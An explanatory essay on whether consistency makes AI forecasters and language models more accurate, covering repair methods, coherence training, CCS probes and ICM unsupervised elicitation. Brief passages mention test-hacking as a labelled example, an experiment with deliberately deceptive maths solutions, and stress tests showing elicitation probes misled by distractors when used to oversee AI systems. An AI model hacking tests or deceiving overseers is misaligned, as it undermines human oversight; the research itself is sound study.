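More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, both in the 2024 tests of ten separate checks and in the forecasts of stock returns. But making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Children with bigger feet read better, for example, because they are older. Testing whether consistency itself helps requires changing a forecaster's consistency and measuring the effect on its accuracy. Researchers have tried this by repairing a forecaster's answers after it gives them and by training a model to give more consistent answers.

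### The repair guarantee

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 30% chance of reaching the 2030 World Cup final (A) and a 50% chance of winning it (B). B implies A, so B cannot be more likely than A. The nearest coherent forecast gives both a 40% chance. The table shows the total squared error of the two probabilities before and after this repair.

| World | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
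| Argentina wins the final | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Argentina loses the final | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Argentina misses the final | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

In the first row, for example, the error is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 before the repair and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 after it. The error falls in every world, so an overseer can be sure of the improvement before the tournament starts.

As with the Mars forecasts, the coherent set is a triangle with the three worlds as its corners. The total squared error in a world is the squared distance from the forecast to that world's corner. The repair moves the forecast to the nearest point of the triangle. At that point, the direction back to the original forecast makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction to any corner. By Pythagoras' theorem, the repair therefore reduces the total squared error in every world by at least the square of the distance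 moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

De Finetti studied this kind of guaranteed improvement for squared errors, and Predd and colleagues proved that it exists for every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the scores of separate answers. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) reports that the result extends to rules that do not simply add scores, and shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. Dragonevskiy points out that, for squared errors, repair also helps in every world when an overseer enforces only some of the constraints.

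The guaranteed improvement is small if the answers are nearly coherent. A forecaster who gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation can repair them to 45% and 55%, which lowers the squared error by 0.0025 per answer. The repaired forecast can still be very inaccurate. Someone who gives 99% to a false claim and 3% to its negation has a total squared error of 1.9210, out of a maximum of 2. Repairing the answers to 98% and 2% lowers the total only to 1.9208.

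Several repairs can each beat the original forecast in every world. Changing the World Cup answers to 40% for both is one, and changing them to 45% for reaching the final and 35% for winning it is another. The second repair scores better than the first if Argentina loses the final, and slightly worse otherwise. Both are coherent, so logic gives no basis for ranking them.

The guarantee also holds only if the constraint is a logical one. If the tournament had no final, as in 1950, and the overseer counted finishing top of the last group as "winning", B could be true while A was false. Then repairing the answers by setting both to 40% would raise the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.52.

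### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried repairing the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates a related one such as its negation, and puts both to the model. It uses the arbitrage metric, which measures inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers. The system calculates the coherent probabilities to which that bettor would move the answers, then returns the repaired answer to the original question. The researchers could repeat the process, each time applying it to the forecaster from the previous round.

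The table shows the results after four rounds on questions based on news articles. Profits are in cents, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Repaired for | Profit on that check, before and after | Average profit over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.0 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 3.6 to 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 1.3 to 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 3.6 to 0.3, and 1.3 to 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.202 |
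| Expected evidence | 1.5 to 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.173 |

Each repair worked on the check it targeted, but the effects on other checks varied. Repairing for negation made the model less consistent overall and raised its failure rate on the And check from 20% to 65%. Two of the repairs improved accuracy, and the other two reduced it. The researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks.

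This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers the total error on a group of related answers. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from each group, and that answer can get worse while the total improves. An extreme case is a forecaster who always knows whether it will rain but gives dry weather a 50% chance every day. On a rainy day, the answers are 100% for rain and 50% for dry weather, and the nearest coherent answers are 75% and 25%. The total squared error halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, but someone who asks only about rain now gets 75% instead of the correct 100%.

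Something like this may have happened with the negation repair. After one round, the Brier score on the original questions rose from 0.185 to 0.204. The repaired answers to a question and its negation add up to 100%, so they have the same squared error. If the repair did not raise the average error over both questions, the unrepaired answers to the negations must have scored 0.223 or worse, because (0.185 + 0.223) / 2 = 0.204. On this explanation, GPT-4o-mini was worse at answering negated questions, and the repair mixed those answers into the better ones. Two ordinary wordings of the same question are more likely to get equally good answers, and averaging them can cancel some random errors, which would explain why the paraphrase repair improved accuracy.

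Whether a repair improves accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and that moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one by that measure guarantees a better score under that rule. ArbitrageForecaster uses a logarithmic rule for its repairs, but the researchers measured its accuracy by Brier score. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 1% in one wording and 50% in another. The logarithmic repair changes both to about 9%, which improves the total logarithmic score but raises the total squared error from 1.23 to 1.65.

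A single round of repair does not even make the system's answers coherent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the second answer to repair the first, giving about 55%, and the third to repair the second, giving about 65%, so the repaired answers still disagree by 10 points. More rounds bring them closer but cost much more. One round of repair on one question, using all ten checks, takes 49 calls to the model and costs about two cents. Four rounds on the same question would cost about $2,500.

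### Prompting for consistency

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried the easier method of changing the instructions they gave to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wanted to know whether improving one kind of consistency would improve others. This matters because an overseer can test or train a model on only a finite list of checks, and hopes the benefits will extend beyond the list.

Telling GPT-4 to answer a question together with its opposite made it much more consistent on negation but not on paraphrases. Strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, a difference of only five groups of questions out of 51. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same instruction reduced violations of Bayes' rule but increased those on paraphrases.

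The researchers also told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering it, which should have made the answers to paraphrased questions match. But the models did not always produce the same standard form for different wordings, and paraphrase violations rose slightly for GPT-4 and more for GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers thought a better prompt might still work.

### FutureSearch's common-sense repairs

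A more successful repair comes from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and has tested the method on its own agents. The company's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine agents on 1,430 yes/no questions. Each agent is a language model that researches a question for several minutes in a frozen copy of the web made before the outcome was known, so the company can score the forecasts immediately.

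According to FutureSearch, the best agents rarely fail simple logical checks, so its repair step targets subtler conflicts. A reviewing model goes through an agent's forecasts in date order, looks for groups that depend on the same assumptions, and revises forecasts that do not fit together. The company measures inconsistency by how far the reviewing model moves the forecasts. The average change per question was 0.96 percentage points for the most consistent agent, which used Claude Opus 5, and 2.04 for the least consistent, which used Claude Sonnet 5.

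These were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. With only nine agents, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.97. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier scores.

The repair improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of these gains were statistically significant. The less consistent agents tended to gain more. A gain of 0.003 is small, but it is about equal to the gap between second and fourth place among the agents. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports that most questions had no related questions, so the repair did not change their forecasts. Where it did change a forecast, the average gain was about 0.0048. The repair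 cost a few dollars, compared with a few thousand for the forecasts themselves.

Unlike the correlations, these gains come from an intervention, so they are good evidence that this repair helps these agents. But the repair uses much more than logic. In the company's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, because they could come from a 7% weight on worlds where Russia invades Austria, 1% on worlds where it invades only other such countries, and 92% on the rest. They imply a 7/8 chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any of these countries.

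FutureSearch calls this absurd, and would raise the first forecast a little and lower the second a lot. Anyone who knows some geography and recent history will probably agree. But that knowledge is a substantive constraint, because in some possible worlds Russia has a quarrel only with Austria, and 7/8 is reasonable.

The original and repaired forecasts are both coherent, so the repair cannot be an improvement in every world. Suppose the reviewing model changes the answers to 8.5% and 0.5%. The table shows the total squared error.

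| World | 8% and 7% | 8.5% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades none of these countries | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Russia invades one of them, but not Austria | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Russia invades Austria | 1.711 | 1.827 |

The repair has a better expected score only if the true chance of an invasion of Austria is below about 4%. Most people would put it far lower, but they would base that estimate on facts about the world rather than on logical consistency.

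The reviewing model's knowledge also complicates the correlation. A model with extensive knowledge of Russia will move an agent's bad forecasts further than its good ones, partly because the bad ones differ more from the model's own estimates. The measure may therefore reflect how close an agent's forecasts are to a well-informed reviewer's, as well as how consistent they are with each other. One way to separate the two would be to have the same model revise each forecast without seeing the others, and compare the results.

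### Reasonable forecasts with a shared mistake

FutureSearch also gives a general argument for trusting consistent forecasts. It says that a coherent set of forecasts can be wrong only if it describes a world other than ours, and that producing such a set takes effort because each forecast must be defensible by itself and all of them must be wrong in a coordinated way. It accepts that an agent could be perfectly consistent and useless by answering 50% to everything. But if each forecast is reasonable, it argues, coherence is most of what remains to get right.

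This is a good argument about errors that vary from question to question. If an agent overestimates one probability and underestimates a related one, the two will often conflict. But when forecasts share a false assumption, their errors can be consistent without the forecaster trying to make them so. The forecaster who wrongly believed that the government had approved emergency funding gave each of 20 bridge repairs a 50% chance. Each forecast was reasonable by itself and the set was coherent, but all 20 were too high.

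FutureSearch has run into this problem in practice. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, according to FutureSearch's (2026) forecast of when the model would return. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, describes an attempt to model the situation using 33 separate forecasts. They covered several explanations for the government's decision, including a misunderstanding, political pressure and fear of hacking. Almost all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained access at once.

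Schwarz thinks the forecasts probably shared a mistake in reasoning, but allows that an unlikely outcome may have occurred. We can't tell which from one case. Either way, comparing the forecasts with each other would not have exposed the assumption, because it was common to all of them.

A repair can also spread an assumption from one forecast to many. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* explains that the repair step chooses one view of the underlying causes and applies it to every related question. Forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and IPO date, for example, would use the same view of the company's prospects.

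Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if a bill passes and no if it fails. An agent that considers them separately answers 20% to five and 60% to the other five. The table compares the average squared errors of these answers with the errors after making the answers equal in two different ways.

| Answers | If the bill fails | If the bill passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of 20% and five of 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
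| All 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| All 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The guarantee covers changing every answer to the average, 40%, which helps whether or not the bill passes. If the reviewing model instead decides that 60% is right and changes every answer to that, the change helps only if the bill passes. The risk may be worth taking if the model has good reasons for its view, and the gains of the nine agents suggest that its views were usually good. But if the bill fails, the five forecasts of 20% will have become worse, the other five will be no better, and the disagreement that might have warned an overseer will be gone.

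Shared assumptions may cause more trouble for long-range forecasts. FutureSearch says its measure does not favour questions about the next 30 days over those about the next 30 years, though it would not rely on any single number for forecasts a decade ahead. In The Transcript Desk's interview, Schwarz mentions a leading human forecaster who expects to lose to AI systems on familiar, near-term questions but to beat them in a world transformed by AI. Schwarz expects AI systems to overcome this weakness but says this is hard to test. If an agent's forecasts about 2040 all assume that the world will keep working much as it does now, they could be highly consistent and all be wrong for the same reason.

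### Training against a betting opponent

Developers could train a model to be more consistent instead of repairing its answers one at a time. Paleka and colleagues suggest repeatedly training a model on its own repaired answers, but they warn that a model could learn to score well on a consistency measure without becoming more accurate.

Dragonevskiy tested training of this kind on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. All the training runs used facts with known answers. Some also included a penalty equal to the profit that the best possible bettor could guarantee from certain pairs of answers. Each pair covered either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English.

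The penalty worked well on the pairs it targeted. Training with it cut the median guaranteed profit on new negation pairs from 23.7 cents per dollar staked to 0.3 cents.

But two of the first four runs had collapsed. Their models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons, such as working out who is tallest from statements about pairs of people. In one form of collapse, the model gave every claim a probability near 50%. In the other, its answers were confident and consistent with each other but no longer depended on which claims were true. A bettor cannot guarantee a profit against either, so the penalty did not train the model away from them.

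Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which penalised the squared error on claims whose truth was known. In the main experiment, eight of ten runs passed the test for stability. Of the remaining two, one clearly deteriorated and the other narrowly missed the threshold. These runs also used a smaller betting penalty, but four more runs with the original penalty had good average accuracy too. Dragonevskiy also kept the best version of the model from each new run, judged partly on its accuracy on other facts, which may have contributed to these results.

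Another set of runs used the calibration term without the betting penalty, so the effects of the two can be compared. The table shows guaranteed profits in cents per dollar staked.

| Training | Negation pairs (median) | Russian and English formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Facts only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Facts and calibration term | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Facts, calibration term and betting penalty | 0.15 | 4.1 |

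The calibration term reduced incoherence on negation pairs, because labels for a claim also determine the right answer for its negation. It did not help with the two formats, where the betting penalty produced all of the improvement. The new consistency partly extended to questions involving chains of three comparisons, which the penalty did not cover. A second model family, Phi-3.5, gave similar results.

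The method was less stable on a larger model with seven billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, close to guessing. Lowering the betting penalty or strengthening the calibration term prevented this in four exploratory runs, too few to show how reliable these changes are.

Training for coherence added little or nothing to the small model's knowledge. Training on facts alone raised its accuracy on new facts from 55.3% to 83.2%. With the calibration term and the betting penalty added, accuracy reached 84.8%, but that difference is within the variation between runs. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the labels, which supplied information about the actual world.

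Dragonevskiy also tried repairing the untrained model's answers by moving them to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked about the same claim in different ways. The guarantee does not rule out such a drop, because it covers squared error, not the number of answers on the right side of 50%. If a model gives a true claim 55% in one wording and 10% in another, the repair changes both to 32.5%. The total squared error falls from 1.01 to 0.91, but the model now gets both answers wrong instead of one.

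Dragonevskiy states that coherence training does not address factual errors. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat, and answers every related question accordingly, gives a bettor no guaranteed profit. The training can correct that belief only through claims with known answers.

For a forecaster, resolved questions can supply those answers. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on outcomes, and it became both more accurate and more consistent. Their reward combined correctness with a version of the Brier score. Rewarding only correct predictions made the model's probabilities less well calibrated, while using only the Brier score version discouraged it from exploring possible answers to hard questions.

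## Labelling data by internal coherence

Coherence training relied on claims with known answers to improve accuracy, but Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) seems not to need them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label thousands of claims as true or false by searching for labels that fit together. In several of their tests, these labels were about as useful as the correct ones.

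If coherence were enough to find the truth about contingent claims, this would contradict the proof from possible worlds. Developers usually steer models with labels from people, so it would also help them on tasks too hard for people to judge.

ICM uses a *pretrained* model, which has been trained only to predict text in a very large collection of writing. "Coherence" in its name means how well the model can predict each label from the others, which differs from the coherence of probabilities.

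### Contrast-Consistent Search

An earlier method relied more directly on a logical constraint. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and shows the model one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the internal activity, gives each text a probability of being true. If these are p for "Yes" and q for "No", the training process adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

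(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%, and the second penalises setting both to 50%. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the constraint cannot explain this success. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 to every question with that property, and p = 0 and q = 1 to every other question. Both terms would then be zero, which is a perfect score. All 2ⁿ ways of answering n questions therefore score equally well, and what a probe learns depends on which property stands out most in the model's activity.

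Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The probes then told positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance, and many of them sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the texts instead mentioned what someone called Alice thought of each review, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever option gave the higher accuracy, which they needed the correct answers to measure. They suggest that claims containing "and" could settle this without labels, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and swapping true with false breaks that rule. This would rule out the swapped labels, but any labels that matched a possible world would remain.

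### How ICM chooses its labels

ICM adds a second measure, *mutual predictability*. For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their current labels, then reads off the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the mutual predictability of the whole set. The full score is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistent pairs,

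where α is a weight that the researchers usually set between 20 and 50.

The consistency rules are simple. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, nor can both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without such rules, the search can get a high score by giving every claim the same label, since the model can then predict each label easily.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair compares the harmlessness of lying and honesty, and the other compares writing correct code with "hacking" its tests, which means passing them by cheating. There are 16 ways to label the four claims, but only four mark exactly one claim in each pair as true. Suppose the model assigns these four labellings the joint probabilities in the second column.

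| Labelled more harmless | Joint probability | Each label, predicted from the other | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 70% | 93% and 93% | −0.14 |
| Lying and hacking the tests | 20% | 80% and 80% | −0.45 |
| Honesty and hacking the tests | 5% | 20% and 7% | −4.3 |
| Lying and correct code | 5% | 7% and 20% | −4.3 |

In the first row, each label has a probability of 0.70 / 0.75 = 93% given the other, and adding the two natural logarithms gives −0.14. All four rows are consistent, so only the model's probabilities distinguish them. The second row, in which every label is wrong, ranks just behind the first. If the model had learned from text in which people usually called lying and cheating harmless, the second row could easily have ranked first.

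With thousands of claims, nobody can try every set of labels. The search therefore starts with about eight claims labelled at random and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given the others.
2. If this creates an inconsistency, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and take the one with the highest score.
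3. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and later in the search.

The last rule lets the search recover from poor early labels. Accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

### Bloggers and poems

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels, or included them as examples in its instructions, and tested it on new claims. The table compares the results with those of CCS and of labels from other sources.

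| Task | CCS | ICM | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

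They also used a variant of the method to train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

The blog posts are the clearest case in which ICM did better than people. Five annotators read pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. The human labels were still consistent. The only rule was that the two posts in a pair could not both be labelled more likely to be by a man, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ consistent ways to label 100 pairs. Reversing every human label would produce another consistent set, with about 40% accuracy.

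In another test, ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The rule against preferring both poems still applied. ICM's labels may have fitted together well, but the model could not have learned the researchers' private preference from its training text.

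### Where the information comes from

The consistency rules were equally strict for the poems and the blog posts, so they cannot explain why ICM succeeded only with the blog posts. It succeeded there because the model had been trained on a great deal of writing by men and women. Much of its training text records what people observed in the world. If men and women blogged differently, or if Boston had less rain than Los Angeles, people would have written different text, and training on it would have led to different labels.

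The maths problems need a separate explanation, because their answers are not contingent. The full rules of arithmetic would determine the answers, but the rule that two different answers cannot both be true is too weak to do so. It even allows every proposed solution to be false. The model still had to identify correct solutions using what it had learned before.

Experiments with random labels support this. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put four examples with random labels in the model's instructions, and accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so the examples must have helped the model use information it already had, perhaps by showing the form of the task. On the blog posts, their model scored about 75% when asked directly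 without labels and about 78% when given correct ones.

One of the consistency rules also introduced information about the actual world. Shrivastava and colleagues report that, for TruthfulQA, the ICM program treated two answers to a question as consistent only if they got the same label when both were true or both false in the answer key, and different labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government. The rule required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to get the same label, so a model that correctly labelled one of them false would also label the other three correctly. Logic alone does not require this. If Italy's government sat in Milan and Rome had outgrown every other city in Europe, "Rome" would be true and "London" false. The information from the answer key probably accounts for only part of the 90.9%, because Wen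 and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

Genuine logical constraints helped on other tasks. If a maths problem has five proposed solutions with different numerical answers, at most one can be right, so when the model is confident in one, the other four are labelled false. Shrivastava and colleagues corrected the model's direct answers in this way and trained it on the result. This worked almost as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. The constraint extends the model's most confident judgment to related claims, so if that judgment is wrong, any correct solution among the others is labelled false.

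A simpler method, *bootstrapping*, worked nearly as well as correct labels on all the original tasks. The model labels some examples, which it is then shown in the next round. With consistency enforced after each round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples.

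They also tried about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000. Correct labels then raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, but labels from the unsupervised methods helped less or not at all, and in some cases accuracy collapsed. (They did not test ICM at this scale.) A likely reason is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while its own labels can only bring out what it already learned.

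The wording of the task also matters, because it indicates which of its concepts the model should use. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post that announced ICM, a reader who had replicated the method attributed much of its success to consistency and to words in the instructions such as "truthfulness". When the reader applied it to everyday moral dilemmas, the labels came to separate restraint from assertive risk-taking, which is a coherent distinction but not one between true and false.

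### A theory of coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in methods like ICM is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", which is the probability distribution the pretrained model gives to complete sets of answers.

Here, the coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of its joint probability under the prior. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A more probable set takes fewer bits to describe, so maximising coherence means finding the answers with the shortest description. This resembles the simplicity rule that gives short programs more weight, with the pretrained model in place of the programming language.

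Their example concerns which sauces someone eats with burgers and with fries. Suppose the prior gives mayonnaise with both a 30% chance and splits the other 70% equally among four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on the burger, with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries then each have a 35% chance, compared with 30% for mayonnaise on either. But the combination of mustard and ketchup has only a 17.5% chance, so mayonnaise with both is the most coherent answer. It is also the most likely to be entirely right, although it gets fewer of the two questions right on average (30% against 35%). All these figures depend on what people actually eat.

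In the main theorem, a learner has some correctly labelled examples and some unlabelled questions. It chooses the complete set of answers that does best on the labelled examples, after a penalty for answers that are improbable under the prior. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that the learner will reach except with some small probability δ. This minimum is highest when the prior is closest to the distribution that the true answers come from, meaning that describing the true answers using the prior takes the fewest extra bits on average.

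Which prior is closest is a contingent matter. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample of real text. This is a reasonable practical argument, but its conclusion does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. It requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers, and it guarantees accuracy above zero only with more than about 2 × log₂(1/δ) labelled examples. If the answers take 100 bits and "much larger" means ten times, that guarantee requires more than about 2,000 labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues add that the best worst-case guarantee may not give the best results in typical cases, and that they have not compared their penalty with others experimentally.

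ICM has no labelled examples, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the learner's method if the prior has already learned from the labelled examples and the number of unlabelled questions is suitable. They give an informal argument for this but no proof. ICM also uses a slightly different score, because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

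They also consider whether the most coherent answers might be false, as in a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining makes most false sets of answers improbable, because they contradict the training text. This works only if the model is already fairly truthful. They require the true answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the prior, and say that otherwise the method may settle on a coherent falsehood. Even this condition is not quite enough, because some false set could be more coherent than the true one. Models trained on invented documents about baking cakes at 450 °F would probably label that temperature correct, since it fits what they have learned.

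One experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can expose deception. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related maths problems. A very small model gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time, but the honest solutions in a group raised each other's probabilities more than the wrong ones did. Qiu and colleagues conclude that making answers plausible together across many contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That goes too far, because GPT-5 did not write its wrong solutions to support each other. Wrong answers can fit together perfectly, as they did for the forecaster who wrongly believed that the government had funded the bridge repairs.

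Pushing coherence too far can also make answers worse. In another experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%. Stopping at the best round would require correct answers to measure accuracy against. In a test chosen partly because the effect was strong, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a mixture of scientific and emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. Its answers became more alike, and it eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

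### Stress tests

ICM's successes came on datasets where truth, or something close to it, was the most obvious thing for the labels to follow. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without this advantage and used them to test CCS, other probes and bootstrapping, a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute.

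In one set of tests, the model received pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, with a distracting feature added to one of them at random. When the feature was a statement that a professor agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Features that are more prominent in the model seem to reduce accuracy more, and a professor's opinion is more prominent than a verb ending.

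Natural distractions did more damage. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Such labels can be perfectly consistent, and the model can easily predict them from each other, because political leaning is also a single coherent idea.

Unbalanced training data hurt performance on a test that resembles a real safety task, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 75%. The effect on maths was less predictable. CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but much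 worse when all were right.

The third kind of test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised method was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths, or more so. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. Some probes had simply learned to tell maths from politics.

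Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, hoping that some would follow the truth. On the politicians' statements, combinations of one type were the only methods whose labels matched factual accuracy more closely than they matched political leaning. But these combinations made a similar mistake with online comments, confusing sexually explicit comments with toxic ones. Combining probes helps less when they all make the same mistake.

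The other remedy was to train a probe on easy claims with known answers, here comparisons of numbers. On the malicious commands, this probe reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Anyone can label the comparisons without observing the world, because whether 61 is larger than 72 is not contingent. But how a particular model represents true claims internally is contingent, and the labels give some information about that. If the model represents truth the same way for numbers and computer commands, the probe can then use what the model has learned about the commands. Neither remedy, nor the two together, worked reliably on all three kinds of test.

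The researchers could detect these failures because they had correct labels for the test data. They warn that someone using such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice would have no such labels, and might not discover the failure until it caused serious harm.
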